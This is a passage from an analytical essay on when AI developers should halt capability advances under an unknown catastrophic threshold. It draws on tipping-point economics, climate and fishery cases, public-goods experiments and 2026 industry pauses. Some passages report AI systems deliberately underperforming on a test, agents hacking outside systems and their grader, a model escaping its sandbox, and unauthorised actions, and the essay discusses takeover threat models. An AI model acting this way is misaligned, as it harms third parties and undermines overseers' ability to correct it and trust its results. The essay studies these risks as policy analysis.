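They contrast the unknown line with a catastrophe triggered by chance events, such as a disease outbreak in a weakened ecosystem. In that case, surviving at one level last year does not make the same level safe this year, and the interval disappears. A 1% yearly risk compounds to about 18% over 20 years at the same level. AI probably involves both kinds of risk. A model either can or cannot help design a certain weapon, but whether anyone tries to use it that way varies from year to year.

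If the yearly risk of catastrophe is the same at every level, the size of the loss doesn't affect which level is best, because no choice of level would make the catastrophe less likely. A developer could use this result to argue for going on, but it would first have to show that a less capable model is just as dangerous.

### Four things that change the answer

The table shows how the best stopping point changes when the developer gets a warning, learns something without advancing, builds safeguards, or has different beliefs about where the line is.

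| Situation | Best stop if L = 0.2 | Chance of crossing | Best stop if L = 1 | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.40 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| A warning comes in time half the time | 0.60 | 30% | 0.33 | 17% |
| Research shows which half the line is in | 0.15 or 0.50 | 15% | 0 or 0.50 | 0% |
| Safeguards double the distance to the line | 0.90 | 45% | 0.50 | 25% |
| The line is more likely to be far away | 0.51 | 26% | 0.33 | 11% |

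In the second row, the developer stops just before the line if the warning comes, and otherwise continues to its planned stop. Because it relies on the warning, it plans to go further, which offsets part of the warning's benefit. When L is 1, the warning raises the risk from zero to 17% because it makes advancing worthwhile. A much weaker warning that detected only 20% of turning points, as variance did in records from British lakes and the North Sea, would lower the 40% risk only to 37%.

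A developer can do better by first researching where the line is. If it learns that the line is in the upper half, it can go to 0.5 without any risk and should stop there. If the line is in the lower half, it should stop at 0.15 when L is 0.2, and should not start when L is 1. When L is 0.2, learning which half the line is in raises the developer's expected gain from 0.16 to 0.27. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, it should be willing to wait about ten years to learn this.

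Waiting is pointless if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Diekert notes that the decision-maker would face the same choice the next day, so an advance worth making then would be worth making now.

Safeguards can raise the risk if they lead a developer to go further. If they double the distance to the line, a developer that stayed at 0.4 would cut its risk from 40% to 20%. But the stopping point that maximises its expected value moves to 0.9, where the risk is 45%. The developer is better off there because it gains far more when it succeeds, but everyone who shares the loss and not the gain is worse off. The safeguards make those people safer only if the developer stops before 0.8, where the risk is back to 40%.

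Believing that the line may be further away changes a developer's decision in the same way as actually moving the line. A developer that wrongly thinks the line could be anywhere from 0 to 2 also stops at 0.9, where its true risk is 90%.

### A climate example

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) added an unknown tipping point to a standard model of the economy and the climate. The model's planner learns from every year in which temperatures rise without tipping the climate. The possibility of tipping lowered the peak warming that the planner should allow by up to 0.5°C.

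In their working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), they assumed that the line was equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far, about 0.7°C above the level in 1900, and 4.27°C. As the world warms without crossing the line, the range where it could lie shrinks, so each further step is riskier. The first tenth of a degree has a 3% chance of crossing the line. If warming reaches 2.5°C without crossing it, the next tenth has a chance of almost 6%.

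A planner who ignored tipping would let warming peak at 3.3°C. One who feared a severe tipping point that amplified warming would limit the peak to 2.8°C. On the paper's assumptions, the chance of crossing the tipping point by 2.8°C is still about 58%, compared with 73% by 3.3°C. The planner accepts such a high risk because the damage from crossing is limited and deep cuts in emissions can reduce it afterwards. A similar calculation for AI would be misleading if nobody could respond after the threshold was crossed.

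Lemoine and Traeger also found that raising the upper end of the range towards 9°C made the best policy less cautious. In fisheries, more uncertainty calls for a larger buffer, but there scientists widen the range around a fixed best estimate. Raising the upper end also moves the best estimate further away. If the developer in the first example knew that the line lay between 0.4 and 0.6, it would still stop at 0.4, but its risk would be zero instead of 40%. Greater uncertainty about the line's location can therefore support either more caution or less, depending on which possible locations have been added to the range.

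### Crossings that can be undone

Repeated trials make sense if people can repair the damage. In *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014) studied a pollutant that causes harm above a fixed but unknown threshold, where the manager can pay to reverse the damage. The manager can then learn from failures as well as successes. If a level of 0.3 was safe and 0.5 was not, the threshold lies between them, and the manager can try 0.4 next. They found that a manager following the best plan might cross the threshold several times before stopping.

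An AI developer can work like this when it tests a model on an isolated computer network, or releases it to a few customers and can withdraw it, but not if it has published the weights or if one failure would leave nobody able to correct it.

### When ground already covered is not safe

The advice to stand still assumes that a developer finds out immediately when it crosses the line. If it finds out later, it may already have crossed without knowing.

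*Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) models one form of delay. In its climate example, summarised in Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019), higher temperatures build up stress in the environment, and the stress can trigger a catastrophe after the temperature has stopped rising. Suppose that stress closes half the gap to the current capability level each year. A developer that jumps to 0.4 and stops has a stress of 0.2 after one year, so it has tested only the range up to 0.2. If it stays at 0.4, there is a 25% chance that stress will later cross the line, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. If it goes back to 0.2, it avoids that risk.

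A company's growing reliance on an existing AI model could build up risk in the same way. Crépin and Nævdal, in *Inertia in risk; improving economic models of catastrophes* (2017), warn that economic models that leave out such delays could lead to substantially flawed policy advice.

*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) considers a case where the threshold has already been crossed but the effects have not yet appeared. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice. After the first crack the skater can still turn back, and the harm depends on how far from the shore the ice finally breaks. The crack warns the skater, but the planner in their model gets no such warning when the threshold is crossed.

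They call the probability that a catastrophe is already on its way the "legacy of the past". Suppose a developer jumps to 0.4, and the harm from a crossing takes two years on average to appear, with the same chance of appearing each day if it hasn't already. The legacy is 40% at first. If no harm appears, it falls to 20% after two years and 5% after five. A developer that releases a new model every four months would take six more steps during the two-year average delay.

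Such delays could occur with AI. A model could plant a flaw in software that nobody notices for years, thieves could keep stolen weights for later use, and users may discover a dangerous use long after release.

For cases where retreat does little to limit the damage, Liski and Salanié find that a planner should stop when:

gain from a further step = d × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′]

π is the legacy and h is the chance of crossing per unit of further advance, if no crossing has happened yet. D is the damage from a catastrophe, and D′ is how much a further step adds to it. The factor d, which is at most 1, reduces both costs because they come later. Without delay, π is 0 and d is 1. In the original example, the gain per step is 1, h is 1/(1 − s) and D is s + L, so the formula again gives (1 − L)/2.

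When a catastrophe is probably on its way, π is close to 1 and the formula depends mostly on D′. If D′ is small, the planner should advance further and enjoy the benefits while they last, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism. They conclude that if retreat would greatly reduce the damage, a planner with a large legacy should instead pull back sharply, wait until it is more confident that nothing is on its way, and then advance again, perhaps beyond the point it retreated from.

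Withdrawing models, restricting access or securing computers now would clearly do substantial good against cyberattacks. The fatalist argument, that dangerous AI is inevitable and developers may as well continue, holds only if such measures would do little good, so it fails for cyberattacks.

The size and timing of past steps both matter, so planners need to know what others did and when. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024) shows that decision-makers can work out the best path if they can observe past actions. A regulator that doesn't know when companies trained their models, or how widely employees used them before release, can't estimate the legacy of past steps.

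### Yudkowsky and Soares's case against another step

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but one of them kills everybody, and the climbers can't see which. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and do not understand what goes on inside.
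2. Training gives an AI goals that differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. An AI much more capable than people would pursue those goals at the cost of human lives, and people could not stop it.
4. Nobody can tell beforehand which step will produce such an AI.
5. The methods for controlling it have to work the first time, because nobody would survive to fix a mistake.

They conclude that governments should halt the development of more capable AI everywhere. In the stopping problem, the third premise makes L enormous. The other premises rule out safeguards, warnings and learning from failed attempts, which are the usual ways of lowering the risk.

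With a large enough L, the conclusion doesn't require certainty of disaster. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no fatal line is within reach and a 10% chance that one lies between 0 and 1. Not advancing is still best if crossing the line is at least ten times as bad as reaching 1 would be good. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to argue that the next step has almost no chance of being fatal, that developers can reduce the danger as they go, or that stopping would be comparably bad.

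Developers largely accept the first premise. The second has some support, since models sometimes behave in ways nobody intended, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately failed an arithmetic test. But unwanted behaviour in a test is very different from a lasting goal that would lead an AI to kill people. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a 2025 review that Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from imperfect alignment with human wishes to catastrophic misalignment.

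The fifth premise combines a strong claim with a weaker one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that he agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get the first critical attempt right, but disagreed that they could learn little from experiments and failures before it. Less capable models do give researchers many chances to practise. It is unclear, though, whether methods that work on a model too weak to take control will also work on one that could, particularly if the stronger model detects when people are testing it.

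### Amodei's reply

Amodei thinks developers can change the odds of an AI disaster, and rejects the idea that they are rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice." He thinks the odds depend on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it and what safeguards they add. AI could also help defend against other AI built carelessly or used maliciously. He accepts that the risk can't be zero, but believes the right choices would make it very small.

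This is a good objection to the simple stopping problem, in which the line stays where it is. It answers Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because they don't believe in fixed odds either. They make their prediction about AI built with anything like present methods and understanding, so the two sides differ mainly over how soon better methods will arrive. If safeguards move the line away by 5 points a year and capability grows by 20, a developer that starts 30 points short reaches the line in two years. Slowing capability growth to 10 points a year gives it six years, and slowing to 5 keeps the distance constant. Amodei's wish to slow development without halting it makes sense if safeguards improve so fast that a moderate slowdown is enough to keep the distance from shrinking, but nobody has measured the two speeds on a common scale.

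His argument also holds only if developers don't use all of their added safety to advance further. In the example where safeguards doubled the distance to the line, a developer that maximised expected value advanced so much further that its risk rose.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The Stanford economist Charles Jones compared the gains from AI with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version, AI raises people's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone while they use it. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, the best number of years T to use AI is the one that maximises:

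e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The first part is the chance of survival, and the second is the value of a year of life after T years of growth. The answer is T = 40 years, at which consumption grows about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33%.

If instead each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, the same method gives about four and a half years and a 4% risk. Economists consider both assumptions about the value of being very rich reasonable, but the acceptable risk differs eightfold between them. Jones also found that people would accept much more risk if AI made them live longer, because extra years of life keep their value while extra money is worth less and less to someone who is already rich. Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases is therefore a stronger reason to take risks than economic growth.

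The 1% is an assumption, and in this model the danger comes from each year of use rather than from crossing an unseen line. The model is mainly useful for showing what someone would have to believe to accept a given risk.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled a technology that some industries can't easily abandon once they adopt it. Society learns about its dangers over time, even without a disaster. In their model, gradual adoption is best because waiting gives people a chance to learn before they commit. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

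## Stopping when rivals may not

The stopping problem changes when there is more than one developer. Suppose two developers face the same dangerous threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and a crossing by either harms both. If one stops at 0.1 and the other continues to 0.4, the chance of a crossing is 40%. It would also be 40% if both had continued to 0.4, so the developer that stopped early gave up benefits without making anyone safer.

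Economists distinguish two versions of this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by continuing regardless of what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. In a coordination game, each party wants to stop as long as the others do, so they mainly need to trust each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as facing the first. Laboratory experiments suggest that uncertainty about where the threshold lies can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

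### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every member lost €15. Each student also had €20 they could not spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money.

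Each student first proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these figures, but they were not binding. The students then bought their chips in a single round, without seeing what the others were buying.

Ten groups played each of four versions. In two, the students knew only that the line lay from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked it afterwards. The size of the loss was also uncertain in two versions.

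| Line (chips) | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Both failures with a known line happened because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Of the 20 groups with an unknown line, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four still had an 80% to 93% chance of losing, and all four lost.

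### Why a vague line does more damage than a vague loss

When the line is known to be 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly, a student who holds back one €1 chip saves €1 but loses €15.05. Barrett had argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases the threat of disaster is enough to hold an agreement together. Uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly matters, because the average loss is still €15 and whether it happens still depends on the last chip.

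When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. The €0.05 payment brings the chip's value to the student to €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1. Each student therefore does better by not buying the expensive chips, even though each one is worth €2 to the group and the group would do best to buy all 200 chips.

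The students' promises also became less reliable. When they knew the line, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% when only the line was uncertain. Yet the students facing an uncertain line had proposed higher totals, averaging 166 chips compared with 152 when everything was known. They told the researchers that they used proposals to encourage others to contribute. A company's public support for a slowdown is similarly weak evidence that it will slow down.

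How precisely must a group know the line? If the line is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of w chips, an expensive chip is worth buying for selfish reasons when:

15 / w + 0.05 ≥ 1

This holds only if w is at most 15.8. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction on another 500 students, with ten groups for each range.

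| Range for the line | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by five chips on each side ended cooperation, as the formula predicts.

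No AI developer can locate the dangerous capability threshold to within a few percent, but the permitted range grows with the loss. If each student stood to lose €150, the formula would allow a range of 158 chips, and even the 100 to 200 version would become a coordination game. Developers who believe that crossing the threshold could kill everyone therefore have a selfish reason to stop, however uncertain its location, as long as they expect the others to stop. The argument is weakest for a developer who thinks the loss would be small or that someone else's warnings are exaggerated. Barrett and Dannenberg gave everyone the same loss, so they did not test such disagreement.

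### A warning halfway through

Real rivals also meet repeatedly and learn as they go. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of six played a ten-round game. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund each round. If the fund ended below a threshold, the players lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

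| What the group knew | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 halfway | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 halfway | 70% |

The narrower warning clearly raised payments in the second half, while the wider one did not. But with only ten groups per version, the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning reached $132 ($22 a player), the total that would have made them completely safe. The early-warning signals that ecologists have tested are much less precise than either warning.

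AI companies also differ from the students because one company can undo the restraint of the rest. The students' chips are added together, so nine generous students can make up for a selfish one. But if one developer builds a model that escapes human control, four others stopping doesn't help. If five developers each have a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others, the chance that all five keep it is 59%. Partial restraint is more useful against threats that grow with the number of dangerous models in use, such as cyberattacks by ordinary criminals.

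### North-east Atlantic mackerel

Governments that share a fish stock have faced this problem for years. The European Union, Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland all ask ICES for advice on mackerel. Since 2010 they have had no quotas that all of them accept, so governments have declared their own. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), catches have exceeded the advice by 39% on average since then.

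The dispute is mostly about how to divide the catch. Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and about 112,000 tonnes in 2008, as the fish spread into its waters. Countries that had fished mackerel for decades did not want to cut their own catch enough to offset this increase. If three countries claim 50%, 40% and 30% of a catch, each may have a reasonable argument, but together they take 120%.

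| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 782,000 | 1,188,000 | 1,057,000 |
| 2024 | 739,000 | 991,000 | 898,000 |
| 2025 | 577,000 | 761,000 | 755,000 (expected) |

ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024), which gave the catch advice for 2025, still put the spawning stock above all its reference points. A year later, after revising their methods and raising the limit, scientists estimated the stock at 2.74 million tonnes, 11% below the limit of 3.07 million. They cut the advised catch for 2026 by 70%, to 174,357 tonnes. Even with that cut, the stock had only a 50% chance of being above the limit in 2027, compared with 61% if there were no fishing.

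In December 2025, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands instead agreed on a total mackerel catch of 299,010 tonnes, 72% above the ICES advice. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* shows that they first noted that advice. Their figure comes from ICES's usual sloping rule, but without the further cut that ICES makes when a stock is below its limit. They could therefore point to a scientific calculation even though they had exceeded the scientific advice. The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it* reports that the European Commission objected to the figure and to having had no say in it.

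The four governments gave themselves just over 79% of the total. Russia, which fishes mainly in international waters, set its own quota at 22.5%, which brought the sum to 102% before counting any catch by the EU or Greenland. World Fishing puts planned fishing by all the coastal states at about 107.5% of the total with the deal, compared with almost 118% without it. Adding Russia's quota to the 107.5% gives about 130%, or 389,000 tonnes.

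The actual catch was probably close to that. The advice for 2027, issued in September 2026, is 352,938 tonnes. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026) describes this as an 11% cut in catches. That implies boats took about 397,000 tonnes in 2026, more than twice the amount advised for that year.

Yet the 2027 catch advice is double the 2026 advice. Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, attributes this to the spawning stock being above the precautionary limit again. Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, puts the stock at 3.2 million tonnes, 4% above the limit set in 2025 but 22% below the level at which ICES starts to reduce fishing. Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, said the improvement "vindicates" the governments' decision.

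That is too generous, because ICES had calculated only a 43% chance that the stock would be above the limit in 2027 if boats caught 299,010 tonnes, and a 35% chance if they caught 435,390 tonnes. At the catch boats seem to have taken, the chance was a little under 40%. The governments made a bad bet, and the stock seems to have recovered anyway, unless this turns out to be another phantom recovery.

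The governments had the same stock estimate, limit and table of risks, so more accurate science would not have settled their dispute over shares. AI developers could similarly agree on a dangerous capability threshold and still overshoot it, because each thinks the others should do more of the slowing down.

### The pauses of 2026

The leading American AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, without any agreement to stop together.

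OpenAI slowed its AI training after a group of its AI agents broke into other companies' systems that summer, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also links the August slowdown, which included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, to an unreleased model that had escaped from its sandbox, an isolated computer environment.

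Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own became known in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. In November Anthropic went further, delaying its latest frontier model by at least six weeks and beginning its 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to build later ones. Amodei presents the November measures as first steps towards voluntarily obeying the law he would like to see.

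| Step | Main reason | Role of a preset threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August slowdown | Incident, and possible Critical cyber ability | Yes, the Critical level |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Two incidents | None reported |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Precaution | None reported |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Precaution | None, applies to each new frontier model |

Of the four cases, only OpenAI's slowdown clearly involved a preset capability threshold, and even there an incident came first. This is some evidence that written thresholds help make companies stop, but accidents have so far been at least as important.

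How much a company loses by taking these steps depends on what rivals do in the meantime. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported, a rival that keeps going increases the length of task its AI can handle by only about 9% in 14 days and 30% in six weeks, but tenfold in a year. Both companies also stopped some training in the same summer, so neither fell far behind the other. Their behaviour shows that companies will stop for a few weeks after a scare, but it is weak evidence of whether one would stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

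The American government imposed some delays too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. When officials judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. These delays came closer to joint stopping than anything the companies did themselves, because one authority applied a similar standard to two rivals. But the government limited releases rather than training, and Fortune says the process had few rules and little transparency.

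### Ways to stop together

Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work, and other developers would pause related work when they heard about it. The developers would analyse the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they met agreed safety conditions. The simplest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

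Under this scheme, a company that finds a danger no longer stops alone, so it loses less by reporting the danger honestly. But a company that is behind could welcome a pause that also stops its rivals, and one that is ahead could avoid running tests it expects to fail. Outside testers would have to decide when a model has failed. The scheme would also start only after someone had built a dangerous model, so it could stop later developers from crossing the threshold but not the first.

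By July 2026, the idea of slowing down had support at the top of the industry. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

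The signatories did not promise to stop anything, so in terms of the experiment, the letter is closer to a proposal for the group than to a pledge. It may still help. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge is valuable in a coordination game, where each party will stop only if it expects the others to, but it would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma.

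In the first step of Amodei's September plan, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which it can do alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

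Amodei also argues that a careful company can get its rivals to adopt its practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for measures that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report, but it is a poor reason to expect rivals to join a long halt. Amodei admits that this influence is strongest for the leading company, and a company that stops for long enough loses the lead.

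His November outline for legislation has five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators inside companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that a rival's models can complete would grow by 46% to 77% during each wait if the law didn't cover that rival, so companies are unlikely to accept the limit unless it also binds their main competitors. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Evaluators make it easier to see whether a company is keeping a promise, but they don't by themselves give the company a reason to keep it.

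The Magdeburg results suggest how a law could supply that reason. Governments can set an artificial threshold whose location everybody knows and punish anyone who crosses it, even though they can't make the natural threshold more certain. A loss-based limit of the kind Pachocki proposes, raised in steps as safeguards improve, could serve as the artificial threshold. In the 100 to 200 version of the game, a student who withholds an expensive chip gains €0.80 on balance. If every cheat were caught, a fine slightly above that would remove the temptation. If inspectors caught only one cheat in four, the fine would have to exceed €3.20. Stopping a developer that expects enormous profits from being first would require a correspondingly large penalty, or inspectors who could halt the training run.

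Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricts trade with non-members, so countries benefit from joining as long as others join. Governments with mackerel fleets have begun to try something like this. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that, since late August 2026, members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission have capped Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. Ships from other members may not refuel boats that carry more, or take fish from them at sea. It is too early to know whether this will work. For AI, the nearest equivalent would probably be to supply advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections.

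### The argument over China

The most common objection to an American halt, and one of Amodei's main reasons for rejecting it, is that China would carry on.

The objection is strongest against a long halt by one side. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If the Americans stop completely, China draws level after nine months, so they gain nine months for safety work. If they go at half speed instead, China draws level after 18 months, but the Americans make nine months of progress in that time, so they still gain only nine extra months. The gain is the same however much they slow down.

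Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The lead in this example is too short to provide that, let alone the many years that Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers necessary. On either estimate, the United States would need a longer lead or some cooperation from China.

The lead may last longer than the simple sum indicates, because developers who are behind can learn from published research and the leader's products. If half of China's progress came from following American companies, an American halt would halve China's speed, and a nine-month lead would last 18 months. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American progress, so a government would be unwise to count on this extra time. Better protection of model weights would also help preserve the lead, because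 a stolen model can erase it overnight.

China also has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI. If its leaders expect a catastrophe to hurt them as much as anyone, the two countries are closer to a coordination game than to a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each side could learn from a hotline that the other has had serious incidents too, though it wouldn't limit either side's training. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in response to the July letter that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

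If an international agreement is necessary, there is a good case for pausing early. Negotiations take time, and a country that has used up its lead has less to offer. Inspection also gets harder as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a training run that needs 60,000 chips today will need 10,000 next year and fewer than 1,700 the year after. Inspectors can find a building with 60,000 chips much more easily than one with 1,700.

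The case for delaying a pause is that it is useful only if people can learn something during it. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter now. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the same reasoning, a pause next year might teach researchers more than a pause today. But anyone waiting for the most informative moment has to know that it comes before the dangerous one. Amodei now thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which removes much of his earlier reason for waiting.

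An early pause by the United States alone would still use up its lead. The United States could reduce that risk by offering a short halt with a fixed end date, and extending it only if China stopped comparable training and let inspectors check. If China refused, the United States would have lost a few months and learned that it could not rely on an agreement. The mackerel deal had no such condition, and Russia added its own quota to those in the deal.
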